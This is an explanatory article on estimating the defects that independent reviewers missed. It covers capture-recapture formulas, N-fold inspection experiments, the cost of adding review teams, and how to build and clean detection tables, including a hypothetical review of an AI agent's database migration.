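# Independent parallel inspections and capture-recapture estimates of undetected defects

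## What the overlap between reviewers says about missed defects

An inspection is a planned review in which people or AI models read a document or a piece of code and record its defects. A defect is anything wrong with the work or missing from it. Michael Fagan described IBM's inspection procedure in an influential 1976 paper, and most later versions keep its core. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, reduce it to preparation, collection and repair. Each reviewer reads the material alone and writes down what looks wrong, the team pools its findings (usually at a meeting), and the author fixes the defects. Inspections can take a lot of effort. For one release of an AT&T telephone switch, Porter and colleagues estimated roughly 1,500 inspections with four, five or more participants each, which lengthened the development cycle from 60 weeks to 70.

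An inspection produces a list of defects but doesn't show how many the reviewers missed. The length of the list is a poor guide, because a short list may come from a good document or from careless reading. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes the usual ways of deciding whether to inspect again. A company can compare the count with its historical average, which works only if its documents all have roughly the same density of defects. It can set upper and lower limits on the count, but reviewers may then be tempted to stop once they have found enough defects to pass. Or it can ask the reviewers how many of the defects they think they found. In one study these guesses were surprisingly accurate, with a median error of zero, but nobody else can check what they are based on.

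If the reviewers worked separately, their notes already contain further evidence, because some defects appear on more than one list. The estimate uses this overlap.

### Errors on the page and things that are not there

Much of the research on inspections concerns requirements documents, in which developers agree on what a system must do before they build it. In Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, 18 professional developers inspected two of these documents in teams of three. One was for a water-level monitor in a steam plant (24 pages, 42 known defects), and the other was for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known defects). Teams that worked from a general checklist or from their own experience found on average 21% of the known defects.

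Porter and Votta sorted the defects into two broad types. A defect of commission is something the author wrote that is incorrect, redundant or ambiguous. A defect of omission is something the work should contain but doesn't, such as a function, a performance target, an operating condition or an interface.

Omissions are harder to see than incorrect statements because reading the document doesn't bring the reviewer to them. If the water-level document gives the wrong level for sounding the alarm, a reviewer who reads every line will come across the wrong number. But to notice that the document has no rule for a broken sensor, the reviewer must already have some idea of what should be there and look for it.

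Inspectors have aids for finding omissions. A checklist can include a question such as Porter and Votta's example of how the system handles input that arrives faster than it can process. AgileConnection's *Inspecting Requirements*, a practitioners' guide, recommends walking through test cases or usage scenarios to see whether the necessary functions are present, and checking that each output in the document is used by at least one other requirement. Without such aids, a reviewer can read every sentence carefully and still have almost no chance of noticing certain omissions, which affects the capture-recapture estimate.

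### Two reviewers, worked through

Reviewers A and B read the same document separately. A finds 12 defects and B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A missed it | 4 | ? | ? |
| Total | 10 | ? | ? |

Together, A and B found 16 distinct defects: 6 that both found, 6 that only A found and 4 that only B found. We only need to estimate the number that both missed, because the other three question marks in the table follow from it by addition.

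A's list can be used to estimate what share of the defects B found. Of the 12 defects A found, B also found 6, or half. If A's 12 are a fair sample of all the defects in the document, then B found about half of the total. B found 10, so the document contains about 20. Together the reviewers found 16 distinct defects, so about 4 remain undetected. Starting from B's list gives the same total, since A found 6 of B's 10 defects, or 60%, and A's 12 defects are 60% of 20.

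In symbols, let *n₁* and *n₂* be the lengths of the two lists, *m* the number of defects on both, and *N* the unknown total. The share of A's defects that B found should roughly equal the share of all defects that B found:

*m* / *n₁* ≈ *n₂* / *N*, and therefore *N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula for the total number of defects. Subtracting the distinct defects already found gives an estimate of how many both reviewers missed, (*n₁* − *m*)(*n₂* − *m*) / *m*, which here is 6 × 4 / 6 = 4.

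In *Probabilities in Proofreading*, the mathematician George Polya (1976) reached the same result for misprints. He supposed that one proofreader notices any given misprint with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. If there are *M* misprints, the two should find about *Mp* and *Mq* of them, and both should find about *Mpq*. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives *M*. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, calls this a conjuring trick. It works because *p* and *q* cancel, so nobody needs to know how good either reviewer is, and one may be much better than the other.

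If the lists keep their lengths of 12 and 10, everything turns on how many defects they share:

| On both lists | Distinct defects found | Estimated total | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 22 | no estimate | no estimate |

Going down the table, the reviewers find more defects between them, but the estimated number they missed also rises. If two careful reviewers keep finding different defects, there are probably many defects in total. When they find none in common, the formula requires division by zero, as a reader of Polya's article pointed out in a reply that Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* records.

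The table also shows that when the numbers are small, one or two more or fewer shared defects can change the estimate a great deal. Krebs, in the ecology textbook *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, notes that the plain formula tends to overestimate in small samples. He recommends a corrected version, (*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4 in the example. The correction removes nearly all the bias once the samples share at least seven members (the example has six), but it does not reduce the spread. One of the textbook's methods for a 95% confidence interval, applied to these lists, gives a total between 14 and 38. Sixteen defects are already on record, so four is the best single guess for the number still missing, but it could be anything from none to about 22.

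### What the formula takes for granted

Writers count the assumptions of capture-recapture differently, but for inspections they can be reduced to four: a closed population, independent reviewers, equally findable defects and correct matching.

Capture-recapture estimates assume a closed population, meaning that the set of defects does not change while the reviewers work. Briand and colleagues regard this as the easy assumption to meet, since all the inspectors usually read the same version of the document. It fails if the author repairs the defects reviewer A found before reviewer B begins. B then cannot find any of them, so the overlap is zero regardless of how many defects are left.

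Reviewers are dependent when one reviewer's finding a defect changes the chance that another finds it. If they discuss their findings during the review, it looks more complete than it is. Suppose A mentions two of her defects to B, who would otherwise have missed them. B's list grows to 12, the overlap grows to 8, and the estimated total drops from 20 to 18. The estimated number of undetected defects falls from four to two, although the document has not improved.

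Dividing the work among reviewers has the opposite effect. In some of their teams, Porter and Votta gave each reviewer a different class of defects to look for and a specific procedure for finding them, and the average share of defects that professional teams found rose from 21% to 38%. But reviewers with separate assignments have little reason to find the same defects, so the overlap shrinks and the formula overestimates how many defects are left.

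The third assumption is that a given reviewer has the same chance of finding every defect, called the detection probability. But some defects are easier to find than others, which the literature calls heterogeneity. Briand and colleagues say this assumption requires the most attention. For example, suppose a document has 20 easy defects, each of which either reviewer has a 60% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 14 defects, and 7.4 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 26, when the true total is 40. The estimate is too low even though the reviewers never spoke to each other, because the large overlap among the easy defects made the whole document look well searched.

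Some defects are impossible for either reviewer to detect. Krebs points out that the estimate always refers to the "catchable population". If a net takes only fish above a certain size, the estimate excludes smaller fish. It also excludes omissions that neither reviewer had any means of noticing. Adding ten such omissions to the document that A and B read would leave their lists at 12 and 10, with 6 in common, and the estimate at 20. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions and that the result is an underestimate of the defects that remain.

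Lastly, somebody has to decide which reports describe the same defect. A missed match has the same effect as a lost tag in an animal count, where an animal without its tag looks like a new one. Briand and colleagues used data from experiments in which one defect could show up in several places in a document, so two inspectors might describe it quite differently, and two people had to consolidate the lists. If the person matching A's and B's reports overlooks one true match, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimate of remaining defects rises from 4 to 7. Wrongly merging two different defects raises the overlap to 7 and lowers the estimate to about 2.

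### Finding more defects and estimating the rest

*N-Fold Inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990) proposed finding more defects in a user requirements document by repeating an ordinary inspection with N independent teams. A single moderator collects the teams' reports and removes the duplicates. According to Porter and colleagues, the proposal rests on the hypotheses that a single team finds only a fraction of the defects and that several teams will not duplicate one another's efforts much. After a pilot study, Martin and Tsai judged the method cost-effective. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) followed it with *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, which used nine teams and a document whose defects the researchers had planted themselves.

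The other method, capture-recapture, is a family of techniques for estimating a population's size from how often the same members turn up in separate samples. It can estimate the number of defects but doesn't find them. Krebs traces the principle to John Graunt's estimate of the population of London in 1662. According to the US Geological Survey's *Introduction to the handbook* (2005), Laplace used a similar approach for the population of France in 1802, treating the year's registered births like marked animals. The Lincoln-Petersen formula is named after the Danish fisheries biologist C.G.J. Petersen, who brought the idea into ecology in 1896 with tagged fish, and Lincoln, who applied it to ducks in 1930.

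The procedure was originally used to estimate animal populations. In the winter of 1932–33, biologists in Minnesota caught and tagged 948 snowshoe hares. They later caught 421, of which 167 already had tags. The formula gives 948 × 421 / 167, or about 2,390 hares. In an inspection, reviewer A's list corresponds to the first catch and reviewer B's to the second, and a defect on both lists corresponds to a tagged hare in the second catch.

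Software testers took up the idea in the 1970s. Mills (1972) planted artificial defects in a program and used the share that a tester found to estimate the number of real ones. This method, called seeding, depends on planted defects being as hard to find as natural ones, which later critics doubted. Basin (1973) used a second tester instead of planted defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the first use in inspections to 1992, by Stephen Eick and colleagues. Eick's group had inspectors search design documents separately before each meeting. They had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, which is encouraging but a weak test, since it is hard for people to judge how many defects they missed.

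Capture-recapture fits well with N-fold inspection because it needs separate records, which N-fold inspection produces. A moderator can meet the requirements of N-fold inspection by merging the reports into one list, but this loses the overlap unless the list also shows who found each defect. With more than two reviewers, the records allow better estimators than Lincoln-Petersen, including some that account for heterogeneity.

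### When the work comes from an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out many-step tasks largely by itself. Suppose a company asks one to move a large program to a new database, and the agent delivers the code and reports that the job is finished. Several reviewers, who may be people, AI models or a mixture, check the result separately and return lists of defects that partly overlap. Some of the defects are errors in what the agent wrote, and others are omissions, such as a table it never moved, an error case it never handled or a test it never ran.

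Whoever then decides whether to accept the work, send it back or pay for another review has to judge how much is still missing. The formula gives an estimate from any two lists that share an entry. How far the estimate can be trusted depends on whether the reviewers were independent, which is doubtful if they are copies of the same model, and whether they had a real chance of noticing the missing work.

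## Running parallel inspections and choosing the number of teams

Two reviewers are enough for a first estimate of how much is missing, but they usually leave many defects unfound. N-fold inspection adds more people, but in N separate small teams instead of one large one. (Here N counts the teams. In the Lincoln-Petersen formula it stood for the total number of defects.)

*The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, 1997) explains why the teams are kept small. In a large meeting a few people talk and the rest stay passive, and the psychological research it cites found groups of two or three the most efficient. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) offers some support from professional work. Each piece of new code at Lucent Technologies was randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers.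 Single reviewers did worst, but teams of four found no more defects than teams of two.

### The procedure

The organiser gives every team the same version of the document, and nobody corrects any defects in it until all the teams have finished. The teams should be about equally strong. Schneider and colleagues tried to match theirs by the members' experience.

The next step is to brief the inspectors. In experiments that Kantorowitz and colleagues ran at the Technion, an Israeli university, every student heard a lecture on inspection and the kinds of defect to expect. In one run the instructor forgot to tell the students to look for missing information and missing functions as well. They found only a few defects of those kinds, and the researchers discarded the run. The researchers published no figures for it, but it suggests that reviewers mostly won't look for omissions unless they are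 told to.

Each member then reads alone and writes down suspected defects. At Lucent, reviewers noted the page and line of each one, which makes it much easier to tell whether two reports describe the same defect. In the Technion version, each member reads only part of the document. This saves time, but members of the same team have little chance of finding the same defect. Only lists from different teams can overlap, so any estimate has to treat the whole team as one reviewer.

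After reading, each team meets to go through its members' notes, throw out false reports and look for further defects. It isn't clear how much the meeting adds. In their 1995 review, Porter and colleagues describe 13 design inspections at AT&T in which only about 5% of the defects first came up at the meeting. At Lucent the figure was 30%. The review also covers an experiment with 21 graduate students in which reviewers who used the meeting time for a second individual search found more defects than those who met.

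Meetings do help filter the issues reviewers report, though. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues reviewers noted while reading were defects that would make the program work incorrectly, and most of the rest were about style or were false alarms. *PBR vs. checklist* (2006), an experiment with N-fold teams, compared checklist readers with readers who were each assigned a perspective, such as a tester's. The meeting mattered much more for the checklist teams, both for finding new defects and for removing false ones. An organiser who keeps the meeting should collect the individual notes beforehand, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards who found what alone.

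Finally, the moderator collects the N lists, works out which entries describe the same defect, settles any conflicts between teams and gives the author a single list of defects to repair. Teams can instead work one after another, with repairs in between. This spares the moderator the duplicates, but it breaks the closed-population assumption and can be slow. At Lucent, running two teams in parallel took no longer than running one. When two teams of two worked in sequence with repairs in between, the median time from request to final meeting was 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. Porter and colleagues stopped using this arrangement after completing only four inspections, and repairing between teams had no clear effect on the number of defects found.

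### What the classroom experiments found

Nearly all the evidence on N-fold inspection comes from students. Martin and Tsai's 1990 pilot study used the requirements for a railroad traffic control system, but later accounts disagree about its size. Kantorowitz and colleagues write that it had nine teams of three students and 99 planted defects, but their table of experiments lists ten teams. Porter and colleagues attribute the nine teams and 99 defects to the 1992 follow-up by Schneider and colleagues, whose abstract also gives nine teams. The pilot therefore probably had ten teams, and the description by Kantorowitz and colleagues probably belongs to the follow-up. They had no detection figures for the pilot and relied on a report that its results matched those of the follow-up.

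In the follow-up, 27 students in a graduate software engineering course inspected the railroad document. The work took 324 person-hours over a week and a half. The results are usually given as recall, the share of the defects present that a review finds. Single teams averaged 35.1% recall, and all nine teams together reached 77.8%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues then tried much shorter documents. One was a two-page specification for a costume shop's stock and customer system, with 18 planted defects, 11 of them omissions. The other was a three-page specification for an automatic missile launcher, with 17 planted defects according to the text, although the appendix lists 21. Teams of three had 20 to 40 minutes.

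| Document | Inspectors | Recall of one team | Recall of all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad control | Graduate course | 35.1% | 77.8% (9 teams) |
| Costume shop | Final year | 38.9% | 83.3% (7 teams) |
| Missile launcher | Final year | 36% | 76.4% (8 teams) |
| Missile launcher | First year | 20.1% | 58.8% (7 teams) |
| Costume shop | First year | 22.9% | 62.1% (8 teams) |

The costume-shop figures for final-year students are averages over three experiments. Teams had 20 minutes in one experiment and 40 in another, and the results were roughly the same, so the extra time did not help on a document this short.

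For a given number of teams, the advanced students' recall typically differed between experiments by only about three percentage points, although one document was about ten times as long as another. First-year students, who had taken only two basic programming courses, did much worse on the same documents. Kantorowitz and colleagues conclude that recall depends mainly on the number of teams and the inspectors' expertise, and hardly at all on the type or size of the system.

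### How different the teams' findings were

Both research groups note that no defect appeared on every team's list, which they take as evidence that separate teams find different defects. On the costume-shop document, most defects appeared on fewer than half of the lists.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if each team has a 70% chance of finding an easy defect, all nine will find it only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). With detection probabilities nearer 35%, it would be extremely unlikely for any defect to appear on all nine lists.

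Each railroad team found about 35 of the 99 defects (35.1%), so three teams would have been enough to find everything if they had all found different defects. The nine teams' lists had about 313 entries but described only 77 distinct defects. On average, each defect that anyone found was on four of the nine lists, so three in every four entries were duplicates. Removing them is a nuisance for the moderator, but capture-recapture depends on them.

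The teams also overlapped more than chance alone would explain. If every defect were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, each team would miss a given defect with probability 0.649. All nine would miss it with probability 0.649⁹, or about 2%, and together they should have missed about two of the 99 defects. They missed 22. There must therefore have been a group of defects that most teams had little chance of finding, however many teams took part.

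*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) makes the same calculation and attributes the shortfall to the students' nearly identical training and shared inspection method. If that is right, the missed defects may have been hard to find only for people who had learned to inspect in the same way, and a different kind of team might find them easily.

The study tested this with 23 undergraduates from different majors at Ohio State University. Some used a checklist, while others built a working model of the requirements with a software tool and examined its behavior in various scenarios. Teams that combined the two techniques missed fewer defects than teams that used only one. Combining majors made no significant difference. The researchers estimated the total number of defects by capture-recapture, so the recall figures are uncertain too. *PBR vs. checklist*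 had a similar result, in that its perspective-based readers overlapped less than its checklist readers and found more defects.

Giving each team a different method should therefore find more defects, but it would also inflate the estimate of undetected defects, as separate assignments do. One solution is to vary the methods within each team and keep the teams alike. Every team then has roughly the same chance of finding any given defect, so the overlap between teams can still be used to estimate how many remain undetected.

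### A model of what another team adds

Kantorowitz and colleagues built a simple model to help managers predict how much each additional team will find. They ranked the planted defects by how many teams had found each one and saw that the detection probabilities fell roughly along a straight line.

In the model, a single team finds the easiest defect with probability *P*, and the probability falls steadily with each harder defect until it reaches zero. The defects before that point make up a share *L* of the total. No team of this kind will find the rest, so *L* is the maximum recall, and Kantorowitz and colleagues use it to measure the inspectors' expertise.

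The recall of N teams follows in three steps. If one team finds a certain defect with probability *p*, at least one of N independent teams finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. Among the findable defects, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and *P*, so the next step is to average this expression over that range. Multiplying by *L* then accounts for the defects that nobody can find:

recall = *L* × [1 − (1 − (1 − *P*)^(N+1)) / (*P* × (N + 1))]

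For a single team this reduces to *L* × *P* / 2. Kantorowitz and colleagues set *P* at 0.9, and they put *L* at about 0.8 for advanced students and 0.6 for first-year students. They suggest guessing an *L* of 0.9 for professionals. In their example, a manager wants to find 60% of the defects with inspectors at that level. Two teams would find 57% and three would find 65%, so the manager needs three.

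The model treats the teams as independent and attributes the whole gap between 98% and 77.8% to differences between the defects, which is a reasonable simplification when all the teams have the same training. But its ceiling of 0.8 can't be right for students whose measured recall on the costume-shop document was 83.3%, and eight first-year teams also exceeded their ceiling of 0.6. With the published values, the model gives 71% for nine advanced teams, while the railroad teams found 77.8%. For seven teams it gives 69%, well below the measured 83.3%.

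The error comes from how the ceiling was chosen. In one of the costume-shop experiments, seven teams found 15 of the 18 defects, and the three they missed were all omissions. Kantorowitz and colleagues took the ceiling from that count, which assumes that no team could find the other three, though an eighth or ninth team might have found one. In the model, recall gets closer to its ceiling with each added team but never reaches it, so a ceiling equal to what seven teams found always makes the prediction for seven teams too low.

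Choosing *L* and *P* so that the curve passes through the measured recall of one team and of all the teams gives a ceiling of about 0.89 for the railroad document, with *P* at 0.79. About half of the 22 defects that the nine teams missed would then be findable with enough further teams. The missile-launcher results also give a ceiling near 0.89, but the costume-shop results give 0.99, which would mean that enough teams could find almost every defect. Two points can't test the shape of the curve, and these ceilings assume that the line stays straight all the way down to zero. The experiments don't show whether a defect that every team missed was impossible to find or only very hard to find.

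The gain from adding another team is less sensitive to this. Once there are three or four teams, the recall added by the Nth team is close to (*L* / *P*) / (N × (N + 1)). *L* and *P* are usually close, so the fourth team adds about 5 or 6 percentage points and the ninth adds a little over 1.

### Students, planted defects and real code

Kantorowitz and colleagues defend the use of students by citing an earlier pair of experiments, one with students and one with professionals, in which almost all the statistical tests came out the same way. But those tests compared inspection methods, so they are evidence that a method that works better for students will also work better for professionals. They don't show that the two groups find the same share of defects, and the choice of N depends on that share.

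There is reason to doubt the suggested ceiling of 0.9 for professionals. With *P* also at 0.9, a single team should find about 40% of the defects, but the professional teams in Porter and Votta's experiment found 21% when they used a checklist or their own experience. Those documents contained defects made by accident, which may well be harder to find than planted ones.

Planted defects let the researchers calculate recall exactly but, as with seeding, the result applies to real defects only if they are as hard to find as planted ones. The costume-shop document had nine planted defects per page, while Porter and Votta's water-level document had fewer than two known defects per page. Some of the planted defects were also fairly conspicuous. For example, one line requires a list of customers active over the last three years, and another, five lines later, has the system delete customer records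 after two years. The students had just heard a lecture on the types of defect to expect, and the researchers ignored anything the students found that wasn't on the planted list. All this probably makes the published recall higher than a team would achieve on an ordinary document.

The Lucent experiment is the best check on the classroom results, because experienced developers were inspecting code that had to work. Over 18 months, Porter and colleagues followed 88 inspections of a new C++ compiler and its supporting software, with reviewers drawn at random from a pool of 11. Each piece of code went to either one team or two.

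The two teams found almost entirely different defects, as advocates of N-fold inspection would hope. But two teams of two found no more defects in total than one team of four or one team of two. Two reviewers working separately found more than one reviewer alone, but only about as many as two reviewers in the same team. Porter and colleagues conclude that a second team may not be worth the extra effort.

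This doesn't necessarily contradict the student experiments. The average piece of code had about 300 lines, and the inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or three or four per piece. With so few defects to find, a second team can't add much, and the two teams' short lists can easily have no defects in common. Porter and colleagues suggest that a second team helps only when there are more defects than one team can find. The comparison also rests on 13 inspections by one team of four and 19 by two teams of two, and counts this small vary a lot. Still, nobody has shown in a comparable industrial experiment that N-fold inspection is worth the extra effort.

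### Weighing another team against its cost

Another team is worth adding if leaving in the new defects it is likely to find would cost more than running the team. To decide, the manager needs to know how many hours one team takes, how many new defects it should find, and how much each defect costs if it stays in.

The railroad experiment supplies the first. Its 324 person-hours come to 36 per team, apparently without the moderator's time. The model, with *L* and *P* chosen to match the measured recall of one team and of nine, gives the second:

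| Teams | Recall | New defects from the last team | Person-hours per new defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35 | 1 |
| 2 | 52% | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 61% | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 66% | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 70% | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 73% | 3 | 14 |
| 7 | 75% | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | 77% | 1.6 | 23 |
| 9 | 78% | 1.2 | 29 |
| 10 | 79% | 1.0 | 35 |

The average time per defect is a misleading guide to whether to add another team. All nine teams together spend an average of about four hours per defect, but the ninth team spends about 29 hours on each new defect it finds.

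The cost of a missed defect is the hardest of the three to estimate. Kantorowitz and colleagues cite cases in which a requirements defect cost 5 times as much to correct during design as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the program was in use. At Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory, each defect found before release reportedly saved an average of 33 hours of maintenance. If each defect found saves 33 hours, nine teams would be worthwhile for the railroad document, but adding a tenth would not.

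Porter and colleagues object that such figures are based on the assumption that every defect missed in an inspection will reach the customer, when testing would catch some of them first. If testing caught half with little effort, finding a defect in the inspection would save only about 16 hours, and the manager should stop after six teams.

The number of defects in the document matters just as much. The researchers put 99 in the railroad document. If a document of the same length had 40, with everything else unchanged, each team would find fewer in the same 36 hours. At 33 hours saved per defect, the fifth team would still save more time than it used, and the sixth would save about as much as it used. A manager doesn't know the number of defects beforehand and has to guess it from similar documents. Kantorowitz and colleagues say their whole calculation can be rough, and so can this guess,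 because the hours saved per defect are so uncertain that precision elsewhere would be wasted.

For a long requirements document with many defects, these figures favour perhaps three to six teams, and more only if failures would be very expensive. For a short piece of code with few defects, the Lucent results favour one team of two. When a missed defect could kill someone, the calculation favours adding another team as long as that team has some chance of finding such a defect. But adding teams with the same training and methods can't raise the ceiling, so at that point it makes more sense to spend the money on reviewers who work differently.

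## Turning separate reports into a table of who found what

The moderator of an N-fold inspection produces one merged list of defects for the author to repair. Estimating what the teams missed also requires a detection table, made from the same reports, with one row for each distinct defect and one column for each reviewer. Each cell is 1 if the reviewer found the defect and 0 otherwise. If whole teams inspected the document, each column stands for a team.

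Here is a small invented table for the database move described earlier, checked by three reviewers:

| Defect | Kind | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds table never moved | Omission | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dates saved in the wrong time zone | Error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer names cut off at 50 characters | Error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No test for restoring a backup | Omission | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No retry when the connection drops | Omission | 0 | 1 | 0 |
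| Old password left in the connection code | Error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column's total is the number of defects that reviewer found, and each row's total is the number of reviewers who found that defect. The overlap between two reviewers is the number of rows in which both have a 1. Briand and colleagues note that some estimators need only part of this information, but with the full table the organiser can change estimators later or correct a mistake.

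The table is easy to read but also easy to get wrong. These are the effects of some common mistakes on the estimate from the two reviewers in the first section, who found 12 and 10 defects with 6 in common:

| What happened | A's list | B's list | On both | Estimated total | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Two shared defects treated as different | 12 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 12 |
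| Three false reports left in A's list | 15 | 10 | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| The same three false reports left in both lists | 15 | 13 | 9 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| Three real defects that only A found removed as false | 9 | 10 | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| A told B about two defects | 12 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 2 |

### Defects that first come up in a meeting

A reviewer's column should contain only what that reviewer noted before any meeting. The meeting's list is a poor substitute because it omits some defects that reviewers had already noted and adds others found during the meeting.

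Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) measured meeting gains and losses in an experiment with graduate students, which Porter and Votta later repeated with professionals. A meeting gain is a defect that nobody had noted before the meeting. A meeting loss is a defect that a member had noted but the team's final report left out. The losses offset the gains, so meetings produced no net improvement in the share of defects found. A team's final list can therefore be about as long as its members' combined notes but contain different defects.

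The moderator can use the reviewers' notes to restore defects lost in the meeting, but defects first found there don't belong in any one reviewer's column. Suppose A's and B's notes give an estimated total of 20 defects, and they find two more when they meet. Crediting both reviewers with the new defects raises the estimate to 21, and crediting only A, who happened to speak first, raises it to 23.3. It is better to leave them out of the table. The estimate then stays at 20, and with 18 defects now on record, about two remain.

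In N-fold inspection, a meeting within a team does less harm because each column records what a whole team found. Defects first found at the meeting can stay in the team's column, provided that every team held the same kind of meeting and didn't talk to the other teams.

### Reviewers who confer or specialise

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) expresses the independence of two reviewers as an odds ratio, which also shows how much dependence matters. B found 6 of A's 12 defects, so B's odds of finding a defect that A found were 1 to 1. If the reviewers were independent, B's odds were the same for the defects that A missed. B found 4 of those, so both reviewers would have missed another 4, as before.

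If the reviewers were not independent, B's odds of finding a defect depend on whether A found it. Let α be B's odds of finding a defect that A found, divided by B's odds of finding one that A missed. Both reviewers then missed 4 × α defects. If they conferred and α was 2, they both missed eight defects, although the formula still gives four. If they specialised and α was one half, they both missed two. We can't calculate α from two lists, because we would need to know how many defects both reviewers missed.

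Giving reviewers different specialities can make the formula overestimate the number of defects. Suppose a document has 20 wrong statements and 20 omissions. Two reviewers who each have a 40% chance of finding any defect will find about 16 each, with 6.4 in common, and the formula correctly gives a total of 40. If one is instead assigned wrong statements and the other omissions, and each finds 60% of the assigned kind and 20% of the other, they still find 16 each, but the overlap falls to 4.8 and the estimate rises to 53. Together they miss about 13 defects, slightly fewer than before, but the formula gives 26.

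Reading different parts of the document has a similar effect, though less predictably. Suppose the 40 defects are spread evenly and each reviewer finds 40% of those in the parts they read. If A skips the last quarter and B reads everything, the estimate is still 40. If A skips the last quarter and B skips the first, it rises to 45. If both skip the last quarter, it falls to 30, because neither can find the ten defects there. Recording what each reviewer read is therefore useful, because the moderator can then restrict the table to the parts everyone read, although the estimate will cover only those parts.

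### Simulations with broken assumptions

Differences in difficulty also raise α. It is about 3.3 in the first section's example of 20 easy and 20 hard defects.

Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, studied such problems by simulating many design reviews. According to El-Emam and Laitenberger, each simulated document had 100 defects, some easy and some hard to detect, and was inspected by five people. Vander Wiel and Votta compared two estimators. The maximum likelihood estimate is the total number of defects that makes the observed findings most probable. With two reviewers, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives this estimate. The jackknife is designed to allow for differences between defects.

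Maximum likelihood worked satisfactorily when the defects fell into a few groups of similar difficulty. Without such groups it could do badly, though it generally still beat the jackknife. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most later evaluations recommended the jackknife instead. The simulated documents may partly explain the difference, since El-Emam and Laitenberger consider 30 defects more realistic than 100.

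Grouping helps because the formula works within each group. In the example with easy and hard defects, each reviewer should find 12 of the easy ones, with 7.2 in common, and 2 of the hard ones, with 0.2 in common. The formula then estimates 20 defects in each group, for the correct total of 40, compared with 26 for the ungrouped lists. But with an expected overlap of 0.2, most pairs of reviewers would have no hard defect in common, so the formula would give no estimate for that group. Grouping needs more reviewers or more defects than a small inspection usually has.

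The moderator must also group defects by their own characteristics. If the moderator calls a defect easy because several reviewers found it, all the overlap ends up in the easy group. Sorting defects into errors and omissions, using the second column of the detection table, avoids this problem. But omissions also vary in how hard they are to find, so this only partly accounts for heterogeneity.

### Removing false reports

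Three false reports in A's list raise the estimated total by five, because the formula multiplies the length of A's list by 10/6. A false report that only one reviewer makes looks the same as a real defect that is hard to find. If both reviewers make the same three false reports, the total rises much less and the estimate of undetected defects falls, but the author still has three nonexistent defects to repair.

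A moderator can check a few dozen reports by hand, but checking thousands has to be at least partly automatic. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI coding agents find defects in 20 open-source projects, using as a reference 2,457 defects that the projects' maintainers later fixed. Two AI models checked whether each of 900 sampled reports described a real defect, and two other models judged the reports on which the first two disagreed. Each model had to try to produce a working demonstration of the failure. The checks cost 86 cents per report.

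One of the researchers also graded 180 of the reports without seeing the models' verdicts. The researcher and the models both reached a verdict on 131 of these, and agreed on 93% of them. That is good agreement, but it excludes the other 49 reports, more than a quarter, on which the researcher, the models or both were undecided.

To estimate how many of their reference defects were mistakes, Paina and colleagues had a model and a person separately review a sample of 100. The model rejected 17 and the person rejected 12, but they agreed on only six. Deciding whether a reported defect is real can be harder than finding it, and the researchers kept all the records.

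Being too strict causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If the moderator wrongly removes three defects that only A found, the estimated total drops from 20 to 15. This mistake is likely because a report looks more credible when two people made it separately. Paina and colleagues confirm that keeping only findings that recur in several runs of an AI model improves precision, the share of findings that match the reference. But with two reviewers, that rule would reduce A's and B's lists to the same six defects, and the formula would give a total of six, with none missed. Whoever checks the reports should therefore not see how many reviewers made each one.

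A reported omission belongs in the table only if the item is really absent and was required. It may instead be in a different place or under another name. Paina and colleagues told the model that audited their reference defects to search the whole project before concluding that a piece of code was absent. They also told it to reject a supposed defect if the later fix only added a capability that nobody had promised. A reviewer may be right that the new database has no audit log, but this is only a suggested improvement unless the agent's task required one.

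### Matching reports

After removing the false reports, the moderator has to decide which of the remaining ones describe the same defect. A's and B's lists give only 120 pairs to compare, and most pairs obviously describe different defects, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of reports. Paina and colleagues tested their matching method on 307 reports from three projects, which gave 17,177 pairs of reports about the same project. Experts had confirmed 67 of these pairs as matches.

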